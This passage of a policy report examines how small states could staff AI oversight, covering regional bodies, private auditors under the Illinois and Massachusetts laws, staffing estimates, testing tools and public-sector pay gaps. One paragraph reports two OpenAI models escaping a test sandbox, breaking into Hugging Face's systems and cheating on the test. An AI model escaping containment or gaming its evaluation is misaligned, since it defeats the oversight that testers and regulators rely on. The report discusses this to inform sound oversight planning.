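The objection about priorities is harder to answer. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Pacific Islands Forum, and if they paid for most of a Pacific AI body, it would probably spend more time on their concerns than on a benefits system in Kiribati. Equal votes help a little. Each EU member state has one representative on the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate, but Marcelin notes that its tasks are advisory. The six Eastern Caribbean states avoid the problem because none is large enough to dominate. But a group of equals has less money and fewer engineers than a group with a rich member, which is probably a decisive disadvantage for overseeing frontier models. For audits of local systems, which need a few people and ordinary computers, a group of equals looks like the better choice.

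### The Finnish-Norwegian proposal

In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" a worldwide institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI models cross agreed capability thresholds. It also asks governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The second request may matter more for small states, but the text does not explain who would employ the experts or pay for them.

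Leaders and ministers from twenty countries, and the president of the European Commission, had signed the call when it was published. Ten of those countries have fewer than 10 million people, including Iceland, Estonia, Moldova and Singapore, but no Caribbean or Pacific island state was among them. By early October, 22 countries had signed, according to Uuk. The United States and China did not sign, and Støre has acknowledged that international control cannot succeed without them. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the call contains no treaty, obligations or sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules (Eriksen 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

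The institution had not moved beyond that stage by November. The Paris Declaration cites the call and commits its signatories to common evaluation methods, information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. It creates no new institution, though its signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. It did bring in new signatories. The United Kingdom and Japan both signed in Paris, although *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) had listed them among the absentees in September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too. Norway intends to follow up the call in 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026). Seven of those eight countries have fewer than 10 million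 people, and together the eight have about 34 million. They already cooperate closely and have far more engineers than the Caribbean, so a joint Nordic-Baltic testing team would be a more realistic first step than a UN institution, but their ministers have not yet announced one.

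## The case for relying on private auditors

Regional teams and treaty bodies would still have to recruit public employees. Under the third proposal, governments would write the requirements and outside organisations would do the testing. Financial regulation in the United States already works this way. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) points out that private firms audit the companies that sell securities to the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and a non-profit board oversee the audits. American policy writers call outside AI testers independent verification organisations, meaning auditors that belong to neither the government nor the AI companies.

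The idea has gone furthest in the American states, which have smaller budgets than the federal government and so find it harder to build their own testing teams. A country of two million people has the same reason to consider it.

### Why private bodies might do it better

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for private oversight of the companies that build frontier models in the United States. He argues that anyone overseeing AI will need to use it heavily, that agencies adopt new technology slowly, and that legislatures underfund even agencies whose work they support. His example is the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips. It has support in both parties but too little money and outdated computer systems. He expects philanthropists to fund private bodies more generously. Companies might also share confidential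 findings more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use the information against them.

The point about funding also applies to small states, whose budgets are vulnerable too. The philanthropic money probably would not be available to them, because donors who worry about catastrophic risks have little reason to pay for an audit of a credit-scoring tool in Kingston.

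The argument most attractive to a small state is that private auditors can pay engineers market rates, while a ministry usually pays on a fixed scale. Ball thinks competing private bodies will probably handle the difficulties of overseeing AI, including hiring, better than a single government regulator. But he says only in a footnote that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may put governments at a disadvantage, and he notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people anyway. He therefore leaves hiring off his list of problems peculiar to government.

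Those two institutes are weak evidence about small states, however. They could offer recruits the chance to test the newest models for a major power, which may have made up for a lower salary. A regulator in Malta cannot offer that, so low pay is probably a stronger argument for private auditors there than in Washington.

### How a private regime works

In Ball's design, the legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies after checking that they are technically competent and independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer chooses one body, which certifies that the developer meets its standards and audits the developer once a year.

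Joining is voluntary, and developers that join get a safe harbour, meaning protection from certain lawsuits. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could not sue the company over the fraud unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the rules. The commission can also revoke the private body's licence, and then every developer it certified loses its protection. This gives companies a reason to avoid the most lenient auditor, since an accident at another of its clients could end their own protection.

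Ball leaves most other details to the private bodies. He says little about what access they would get or who would read their reports, and he expects developers to choose among the bodies partly on cost. The idea of competing private regulators comes from a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the system would cover, as Ball discloses.

### Illinois and Massachusetts

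American states have had to settle these details in legislation. California's attempt to require audits failed in 2024, and New York's law lost its audit requirement before the governor signed it. Illinois succeeded with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act covers frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

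According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept to the safety framework it wrote and published. If the developer promised to test each new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor finds out whether it ran the tests. The auditor doesn't judge whether the promise was adequate, and a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can break. The auditor must be independent and experienced, and gets access to the necessary materials under the developer's confidentiality rules. However, DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

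The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would go further by requiring outsiders to assess the models as well as the paperwork. Besides the annual compliance audit, independent evaluators would assess each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. They would have access to the company's most capable models and could question its staff, though the company could make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. They would also examine the company's own risk report and say whether they disagreed with its conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. The evaluators themselves would then publish a version of their findings.

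| | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Checks the company against its own safety framework | Checks the company's compliance with its safety practices |
| Independent evaluation of the models | None required | At least every 120 days |
| Who hires the auditor | The company | The company |
| Who gets the full audit report | The company; no state body has an explicit right to it | The company; the attorney general gets a redacted copy |
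| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027, if the bill passes |

The Massachusetts version may never become law. The House passed the bill in early July without any rules on frontier AI, and the Senate added them when it passed its own version on 24 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July. The talks were still going on in early December. The bill expires if it does not reach the governor by 5 January 2027, and *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish all its outstanding bills by then. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI objects to its AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

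A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest developers nationwide and an assessment of whether their safety practices are good enough. Irwin thinks it unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

### Too few auditors

Irwin found in a November 2026 Transformer article that too few people are qualified to staff a system as demanding as the one in Massachusetts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but said a concerted effort could meet it.

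If five companies were large enough for the law to cover, Illinois would need five audits a year. Massachusetts would need five audits and at least 15 evaluations, each covering every category of catastrophic risk. The Massachusetts proposal asks the attorney general to draw up a plan for funding new evaluators and setting standards for them, but allows a year to do so. Evaluations could start as early as January 2027, so more evaluators would be needed before the plan to increase their number was in place.

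The argument from hiring is weaker because higher salaries do not immediately create new specialists. A private auditor that can pay more than a ministry will hire more of the existing ones, but if 30 people in a region can test a frontier model, moving ten of them from public institutes to private firms still leaves 30. Regulators would also have fewer people able to check the firms' work. Private auditors also have to compete for staff with AI companies, which can outbid both them and governments.

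Higher pay could still enlarge the pool over several years. Accounting firms recruit and train graduates because the law guarantees demand for audits, and AI audit firms might do the same once a law requires AI audits. Ball also expects AI agents to let small teams do far more. But small states need auditors now, and demand created by American laws may take up most of the supply first.

Representative Sara Jacobs told Transformer that a bill she is preparing with Don Beyer would have the US government do some of the auditing until enough private organisations exist. This would be particularly hard for a small state to copy, because a government can do the auditing only if it already has technical staff.

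### Who the auditors depend on

In both state designs, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. It wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

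The Massachusetts proposal would bar auditors from depending financially on the developer or accepting payment that varies with the result. Before each job, the auditor would send the attorney general a certificate listing its funding and any recent work for the company. The attorney general would look for government or pooled money to replace the company's fees. Evaluators have suggested similar rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it.

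In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent. Bak-Coleman says that many of its twelve organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with existential risks from AI among other causes, and that their staff move between evaluators, donors and AI companies. Bak-Coleman's sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in the Forum's detailed standard. For example, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

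Ties like these do not show that any particular evaluation was wrong. The most difficult objection is that an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody has offered it anything. A law that forces companies to admit an auditor reduces that pressure, but a company that can pick a different auditor next year still has some power over this one. A regulator could remove most of that power by assigning auditors itself.

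Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry jobs off auditors' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Strict independence rules like these make the shortage of technical staff worse, because much of the expertise is in the industry. With a cap of one third, an auditor with 12 employees could hire only four people with industry experience.

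### What changes for a small state

A small state could copy the Illinois law but might be unable to enforce it. A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and leaving a market of 300,000 people could cost a developer less than a yearly audit. Ball's safe harbour would be no more effective, because American developers mainly fear lawsuits in American courts and would gain little from protection against lawsuits in Jamaica.

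Small states can use the audits that larger governments require. Ball argues that private organisations work across borders more easily than governments do, and a licence or a report from one country could in principle serve another. If the Massachusetts bill passed, a regulator in Barbados could read the public versions of the evaluations free. But those evaluations would cover catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, and would not show whether a lending tool treats Barbadian applicants fairly. For lesser harms, the bill only asks the attorney general to look into licensing evaluators.

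The state has more power over local uses of AI, since it can demand independent audits from the banks it licenses and the vendors it buys from. But an audit costs a small bank more per customer. A $100,000 audit would cost 2.5 cents per customer for a bank with four million customers and $2.50 for a bank with 40,000. Banks that use the same product could share one audit, or several regulators could agree to accept the same audit.

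Small states may also lack the competition that Ball relies on to keep auditors honest. A country with three banks will not support several audit firms. If it licenses only one, revoking the licence would leave nobody to do the work, and the firm would know it. A local firm would probably also earn money from the same banks in other ways, which the Forum's conditions would rule out. Foreign firms avoid both problems, but they may know little about local dialects and lending practices, and they will tend to serve their large American clients first.

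As with foreign tests, the government still needs an official who can judge the auditor's work. If an auditor reports that a hospital chatbot gave safe advice in 97 percent of 500 test conversations, the official should ask to see the 15 failures. If all 15 concerned feverish infants, the hospital should stop using the chatbot for children.

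## How many people AI oversight takes

The three approaches need different numbers of technical staff, from a full team of national auditors to one or two people who can judge other people's work. The best-known staffing figures, in the hundreds, are for bodies that test frontier models. Most small states will not try to do that, and the oversight they need takes far fewer people.

### What other industries suggest

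*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical devices, credit ratings, company accounts, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The researchers recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it for each regime. They also scored each industry on how much harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain its risks are, how hard a company's claims are to check and how sensitive the information is. They based the scores on public proxies, such as the British government's register of national risks for possible harm.

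Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with high scores and few large companies. American officials take part in every stage of auditing aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the laboratories.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to advanced AI. They want public bodies, or auditors those bodies appoint, to run tests that involve dangerous information or deep access to a model, such as attempts to make it help with a biological weapon. Private firms could check a company's management and most of its security. With government accreditation, they could also run standard tests that need only the access an ordinary customer has.

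The researchers estimated the staff this would take by dividing the number of people who do auditing work at each American regulator by the revenue of the industry it regulates. They then applied these ratios to the American generative AI industry, whose 2024 revenue they put at $25 billion.

| American regime | Government staff who audit | Same ratio applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
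| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The paper concludes that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's risks stay high and a few companies dominate the industry. The estimate depends on AI being more like aviation than like accounting, and it is rough even then. The researchers often had to split an office's staff evenly among its listed duties. The paper also scales staff by revenue, so doubling the industry's sales doubles the estimated number of auditors, even if companies release no more models. The researchers acknowledge that revenue may not track the demand for audits. They do not measure whether any of the nine regimes works well,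 so a regulator's current size is weak evidence of how large it should be.

In the bottom rows, the figure for company accounts is misleadingly low. It counts two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission and leaves out the non-profit board, with hundreds of employees, that inspects the audit firms. The radio figure gives supporters of private auditors a better precedent for a few officials overseeing a lot of private work. By the paper's estimate, about seven people at the communications regulator and one at the national standards institute run that system. But the tests for radio devices are standardised, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

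The revenue method yields zero auditors for a small state with no AI developers, because the state has no developer revenue to put into the formula. The study also excludes audits of products built on the models, which are most of what a deployer state has to check.

### The work behind one model

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts how many people it takes to audit one advanced model. Three worked at AI companies, three at regulators, two at universities and three at non-profits. In the first half of 2024, they gave figures for audits at the time and for audits one to three years later if the risks proved serious.

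Automated question-and-answer tests needed one to three people for a week. The experts expected tests that rely on human ingenuity to take far more work. Having specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities would take 10 to 100 people for a month. They gave the same range for building software around a model to draw out its full abilities, studying how people behave when they use it, and estimating its effects on society. Together, these four kinds of test would take between three and 33 person-years for a single model. That range is too wide to be much use for planning a budget. The paper's main text suggests a smaller team of up to a dozen auditors for a single threat.

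Reading the results takes fewer people. In 2024 the experts thought that judging the evidence from a model's evaluations took fewer than two people for a month, and three to 20 in the later, more demanding case. That figure best fits a state that relies on tests done abroad, although the experts had in mind the main auditor, who has to reach a verdict and make recommendations. A second reader in another country should need less time.

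### What existing bodies employ

The AI Security Institute in London has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to the British government's supercomputers. It tests models before and after release and researches ways to make them safer, but it is a research organisation, not a regulator. METR, an American non-profit, has about 30 employees. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that METR needs that many even though it concentrates almost entirely on the dangers of AI agents acting on their own.

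On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained powers to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission gave a slightly higher number in reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that its AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). Many of the others promote the use of AI or work on robotics, but a separate compliance unit shares the enforcement, so 36 understates the number of people involved.

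Almost everyone who has commented on the EU's AI Office thinks it is too small. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 people to implement the rules, and said the British institute already had over 150. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the whole AI Act, Gardhouse and colleagues report. More recently, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Commission planned to hire another 53 people, partly to run a sandbox.

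These requests are for a safety unit three to five times its present size, which would bring the EU roughly level with Britain. They also fall within the range that Stein and colleagues suggest, but this is not independent confirmation, since the British institute is the obvious model for anyone proposing a number.

A separate open letter, sent to the EU's heads of government in November, says EU staff should be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Checking a company's claims takes fewer people than repeating all of its tests. For instance, if a vendor reported 500 test results, a small state could choose 20 at random and run those tests again.

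National authorities are a closer comparison for a small EU member than the AI Office is. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a German draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 posts for the national body, whose duties would include running a sandbox and answering companies' questions. At the same ratio of posts to population, Ireland would have about six people and Malta less than one. Neither country could cover the range of expertise that Article 70(3) requires with so few staff.

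Evidence from small states is thin. Ireland's announcements give no headcount for its AI Office, and Shareef's figure of one to five specialists at many small island regulators is only an estimate. Singapore's AI safety institute is the most interesting small-state case because it leads international tests. But it operates from a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, so anyone comparing its headcount with the British institute's would first have to separate the people who test models from academics doing other research.

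### Estimates for each job

The table gives a low and a high number of full-time technical staff for each oversight job. It covers one country and assumes that each person works 40 weeks a year after leave and training.

| Job | Low | High | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | 30 | 100 or more | Sourced: METR's whole staff and the British institute's technical staff |
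| Auditing deployed systems | 2 | 12 | Inference |
| Judging someone else's evaluations | 1 | 13 | Part sourced (time per model, from Stein and colleagues), part inference (six models a year) |
| Handling incidents | 2 | 6 | Inference |

The number of auditors a regulator needs depends on how many systems it chooses to examine. Ten audits a year, each taking one person five weeks, add up to 50 weeks of work. That is slightly more than one full-time job, so the regulator needs two people. Thirty audits a year, each taking two people eight weeks, would need 12 people.

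Suppose staff must judge the evaluations of six important models each year. If each takes one person a month, which fits the experts' figure for 2024, the work takes about 26 person-weeks, well within one post. If each takes 20 people a month of full-time work, the top of the range for the more demanding case, it takes 520 person-weeks, or 13 posts.

Incident response depends more on having someone available than on hours of work. Two people can take turns being on call, which is tiring but workable when legal deadlines are measured in days. Keeping someone at a desk day and night takes just under six people, because a week has 168 hours and an employee who works 38 hours a week for 40 weeks a year covers about 29 of them on average.

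Excluding frontier models, the low figures total five people and the high ones 31. Malta or Trinidad and Tobago could employ five. A regulator could manage with three if the same people did two jobs, but audits would then stop whenever there was an incident. If a regional team or private firms did the audits (the second row), the regulator would need three to 19 people, but someone would also have to judge those audits.

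Most of the difference between five and 31 staff depends on policy. A regulator that investigates only complaints and the riskiest purchases can stay near the bottom of the range. AI Founders expects the EU to enforce its rules selectively in this way while its team is small. But under this approach, nobody looks for problems that the people affected cannot see, such as a lending tool that scores one district lower than another.

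### What AI tools can take over

The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. A tester supplies a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect gives a model the tasks, along with tools such as a command line if the test needs them, and records every run. A small regulator can use Inspect instead of building its own testing software, which could take an engineer months.

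Running simple tests also costs little. If a regulator asks a chatbot 500 questions ten times each, and each exchange uses 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that companies charge by), the whole test costs $100 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Tests in which a model works through a long task are far more expensive. Fifty hacking tasks, tried ten times each at 5 million tokens per attempt, would cost $25,000 at the same price. The British institute found in March 2026 that models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them use more computing power, a result that Gardhouse and colleagues cite. A low-budget test can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless, so someone reading a foreign report should check how much the testers spent on each attempt.

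AI agents can also do some of the auditor's work. An agent can write the code that connects a hospital's chatbot to Inspect, clean years of badly kept loan records, or translate test questions for a person to correct. Suppose an auditor spends ten of an audit's 25 working days cleaning data and writing and running tests, and an agent cuts those ten days to two. The audit then takes 17 days, and one auditor can finish nearly 12 a year instead of eight.

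This would reduce the 12 auditors at the high end of the table to about eight. At the low end, ten audits would take 34 weeks instead of 50. One person could manage that, but the regulator would still want a second auditor as cover. AI tools therefore reduce headcount less in the smallest regulators than in larger ones, though they let the same two people examine more systems. The saving would disappear if the number of systems that need auditing grew by half, which is quite possible because the same tools make software cheaper to build.

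Models can also mark the answers, but they make mistakes. If a model with a 5 percent error rate marked the 500 hospital chatbot conversations, it would catch about 14 of the 15 unsafe answers and wrongly flag about 24 of the 485 safe ones. An official would then read about 38 conversations instead of 500, but would miss about one unsafe answer. To learn the model's error rate, the regulator would first need a person to mark a sample. If the same company built both the chatbot's model and the marking model, the marking model may also miss the kinds of mistakes the chatbot makes.

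### What still needs people

Choosing what to test is partly a legal decision. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not agree on the EU risk category for nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. One unclear case is an AI agent that trains a company's employees. If this counts as vocational training, the system is high-risk and its provider must supply far more evidence. AI can set out the arguments for both readings, but an official has to choose one and apply it to the next company as well.

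Building a realistic test takes knowledge of where people will use the system. A model can write a thousand medical questions in an hour, but someone who has spent a morning in a clinic in Suva will know that patients mix Fijian, Hindi and English in a single message and often describe a child's fever without giving a temperature. Some tests also need human subjects. Finding out whether a chatbot leads patients to delay seeing a doctor requires patients, or at least volunteers acting as patients, and staff to recruit them and protect their data.

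Unlike lending tools, AI agents can escape during testing, so testers must also keep them contained. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test, according to Stan. If one of the world's best-funded laboratories can lose control of a test, a regulator with a single engineer should not try to run similar ones.

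Interpreting results is hardest after an accident involving an AI agent. If an agent that manages hospital bookings cancels a week of dialysis appointments, the model may have misread an instruction, the hospital's calendar may have returned the wrong dates, or a clerk may have given the agent too much authority. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that such causes are hard to separate because several companies may each hold part of the record. A model can search the logs in minutes once the regulator has them, but people have to obtain them from companies that may blame one another, and then decide which company must change its system.

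A regulator also has to defend its findings. If it fines a bank over a biased credit-scoring tool, the bank's lawyers will ask why the auditor chose to compare two particular groups of applicants, how many records the auditor discarded, and whether the gap could have arisen by chance. Software can supply the calculations, but the auditor has to explain these choices to a judge who may know no statistics, perhaps two years after making them. If the regulator has only one technical employee, that person may have left by then. A second person can repeat the main calculation in a few days before the regulator issues the fine, and would then also be able to testify.

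## What the pay gap does to recruitment and retention

A small state can lose its trained AI auditors to better-paid jobs at home or abroad. Local companies may hire them, such as a bank that wants its lending model checked before the regulator does it, and so may foreign companies or richer governments that need the same work. Raising salaries to match local banks would close the pay gap at home but might barely narrow the gap with employers abroad.

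### What the jobs pay

In 2024 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority advertised for someone to investigate breaches of the AI Act, but its advert, *Senior Officer (AI Supervision and Market Surveillance)*, gave no salary. Similar Maltese posts give an idea of the pay. In autumn 2026 the country's communications regulator offered €37,925 to €50,075 for a senior cybersecurity expert with at least seven years' experience, according to MCA's *Career Opportunity*. It also offered a performance bonus of up to 15 percent, a "market corrector" of up to 10 percent and about €3,000 in allowances. Someone at the top of the range who received every extra in full would earn about €65,600. Diacono's *Malta Government Seeking Chief AI Officer* reported that the government was also looking for a Chief AI Officer to coordinate AI projects across the public service, at a salary of €45,904 in 2026.

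Ireland pays considerably more. In August 2026 its civil service offered €83,113 to €103,576 for managers of government computer systems and their security, according to publicjobs' *ICT Infrastructure, Security and Operations Delivery Manager in the Civil Service*. Ireland's data protection regulator recruited two technologists at the same grade, Assistant Principal, according to its *Senior ICT Technologist* (2025).

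The table compares these salaries, in euros, with those in London, in Brussels and at AI companies. It uses exchange rates from autumn 2025, when a pound was worth about €1.14.

| Job | Pay per year | In euros, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Malta: technical specialist at the communications regulator, 3–4 years' experience | €30,750–€38,994 | 31,000–39,000 |
| Malta: senior cybersecurity expert, 7–8 years' experience | €37,925–€50,075 | 38,000–50,000 |
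| Ireland: junior computer specialist, civil service | €38,419–€62,601 | 38,000–63,000 |
| Ireland: senior technical manager, civil service | €83,113–€103,576 | 83,000–104,000 |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 | 47,000–101,000 |
| AI Security Institute, London, most technical offers | £65,000–£145,000 | 74,000–165,000 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies, 2025 | Often $1 million or more | 850,000 or more |

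The last row is less exact than the others. It comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at the top companies could easily earn seven-figure packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures are for total pay, usually including shares, at a handful of companies, and most engineers in Dublin or Valletta could not get such an offer. But a $1 million package is about five times the highest salary at the British institute and eight times the highest at the EU's AI Office, so no public employer competes with these companies on money.

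Few Maltese officials will get an offer from a leading AI company, but a job in Brussels is a more realistic prospect. In 2024, a technology specialist with two years' experience who moved there with a partner and no children could expect about €4,180 a month after tax, or about €50,200 a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. That is slightly more than the top of the 2026 pay range, before tax and extras, for Malta's senior cybersecurity expert. Rent in Brussels may use up part of the difference, but the Maltese post requires five more years of experience.

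The gap inside Malta is harder to measure. Diacono writes that people in private technology jobs with much less responsibility earn significantly more than the Chief AI Officer would, but gives no examples. Archer IT Recruitment advertised for an *Assistant Data Innovation Engineering Manager* with at least four years in data or AI, at €40,000 to €45,000, but it was probably filling a public job, because Malta's financial regulator has advertised a post with the same title.

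Ireland and Malta seem to face their larger pay gaps with different employers. A senior Irish official earns roughly what the British institute pays at its lower levels, so Ireland is less likely to lose staff to the institute than to the American technology companies with offices in Dublin. A Maltese official can double her salary by moving to London without leaving public service. The adverts are for different jobs, though, and none of the Irish or Maltese salaries in the table is for an AI auditor.

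### How the British institute pays more

The AI Security Institute is part of the civil service, but it pays much more than most departments do. *Misuse Red Team*, a 2026 job advert from the institute, lists five pay levels. Level 5 pays £105,000 to £115,000, of which £61,620 is base pay and £43,380 to £53,380 is a "technical allowance". Employees receive both together and can spend the allowance on anything. The government's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of base pay alone, or about £17,900 a year at Level 5. If the whole £105,000 were base pay, the contribution would be about £30,400, so using an allowance saves the government about £12,600 a year for each person on that salary. Base pay is the same at Levels 6 and 7, so anyone promoted from one to the other gets the whole rise as allowance.

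To fund these salaries, the institute counted them as research and development under capital spending, according to *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention* (Markson, 2025). At the time, a digital specialist at grade 7, a senior civil service grade, could earn at most £78,000 in most departments and about twice that at the institute.

### Two estimates of the same gap

Two reports published a day apart in January 2025 estimated how far British civil service pay lags behind private pay for technical architects, who design an organisation's computer systems. Joseph Jarnecki and Natasha Buckley, writing for the policy initiative UK Day One, put the gap at £17,000 a year, while a review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put it at £30,000. Markson gives both figures without the methods behind them. Jarnecki and Buckley called their estimate rough,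 and the two teams may have used different salary surveys. They may also have handled pay supplements differently. Some departments give these to digital staff under an optional scheme, so the gap would be smaller in those departments.

Neither figure measures the full pay gap if it leaves out pensions. Suppose a civil servant earns £60,000 and a private architect earns £77,000 with a 5 percent employer pension contribution. At the institute's rate, the civil servant's employer contributes about £17,400 to her pension, against £3,850 for the architect, so the gap in total pay is only about £3,500. If the salary gap is £30,000, the gap in total pay is about £17,000. But a 28-year-old with rent to pay may care little about a pension she will draw in 40 years, so the salary gap is still the better guide to whether she will take the job.

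Jarnecki and Buckley claimed a much larger gap in *To truly modernise public services*, an opinion article in Civil Service World. They wrote that cybersecurity specialists could earn five to seven times as much in the private sector, which would mean £300,000 to £420,000 for a civil servant on £60,000. Their figure for architects is an average, but this one is what a specialist can earn, presumably at the top of the market. A small state that took it as the normal gap would conclude that raising pay was pointless, even though an extra £17,000 or £30,000 per person is affordable for a team of five.

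### Whether pay decides who applies

Officials who hire technical staff mostly blame pay for problems with recruitment and retention. In early 2024 Alex Chisholm, then chief operating officer of the British civil service, called it the most common reason for failed recruitment. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in May 2025 that technology companies were hiring away the technical people countries needed to regulate AI (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*). Neither gave figures for how many people had left or where they had gone. Officials also have a reason to blame pay, because doing so supports requests for larger budgets. A senior official quoted in the British government's review blamed inflexible working arrangements as well as salaries.

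Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had hundreds of applicants for two senior AI posts in October 2026, according to *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles* (2026), EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg interview with the authority's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu. One post was to lead research on AI agents and data science, and the other was to run a department of about 70 people that protects the authority's own technology. Rusu was speaking the day after applications for the research post closed, so the authority probably did not yet know how many applicants were good. Nobody has reported whether the people it chose accepted, or what the jobs paid.

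The same level of interest would produce very few applicants in a small country. Suppose 300 people applied in Britain and one in 20 was qualified, leaving 15 to choose from. Malta has less than one hundredth of Britain's population, so it would proportionally get two or three applicants, with a more than 80 percent chance that none was qualified. Malta can also recruit from the rest of the EU, but the MDIA's 2024 advert for an AI supervision officer required Maltese as well as English, which excludes almost everyone outside Malta. The MDIA's *Manager (Cybersecurity)* listed Maltese only as a preference in 2026. Dropping the Maltese requirement for AI auditors would cost nothing, although someone in the office would still need to read Maltese records.

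The best evidence that motives other than pay matter comes from the AI Security Institute. Its researchers test models before release, and they can publish their work and deal directly with the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* also lists visa sponsorship for almost all nationalities in technical jobs. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Both could probably have earned more at an AI company. But the institute also offers high pay, so its success does not show how many people would have come for an ordinary civil service salary.

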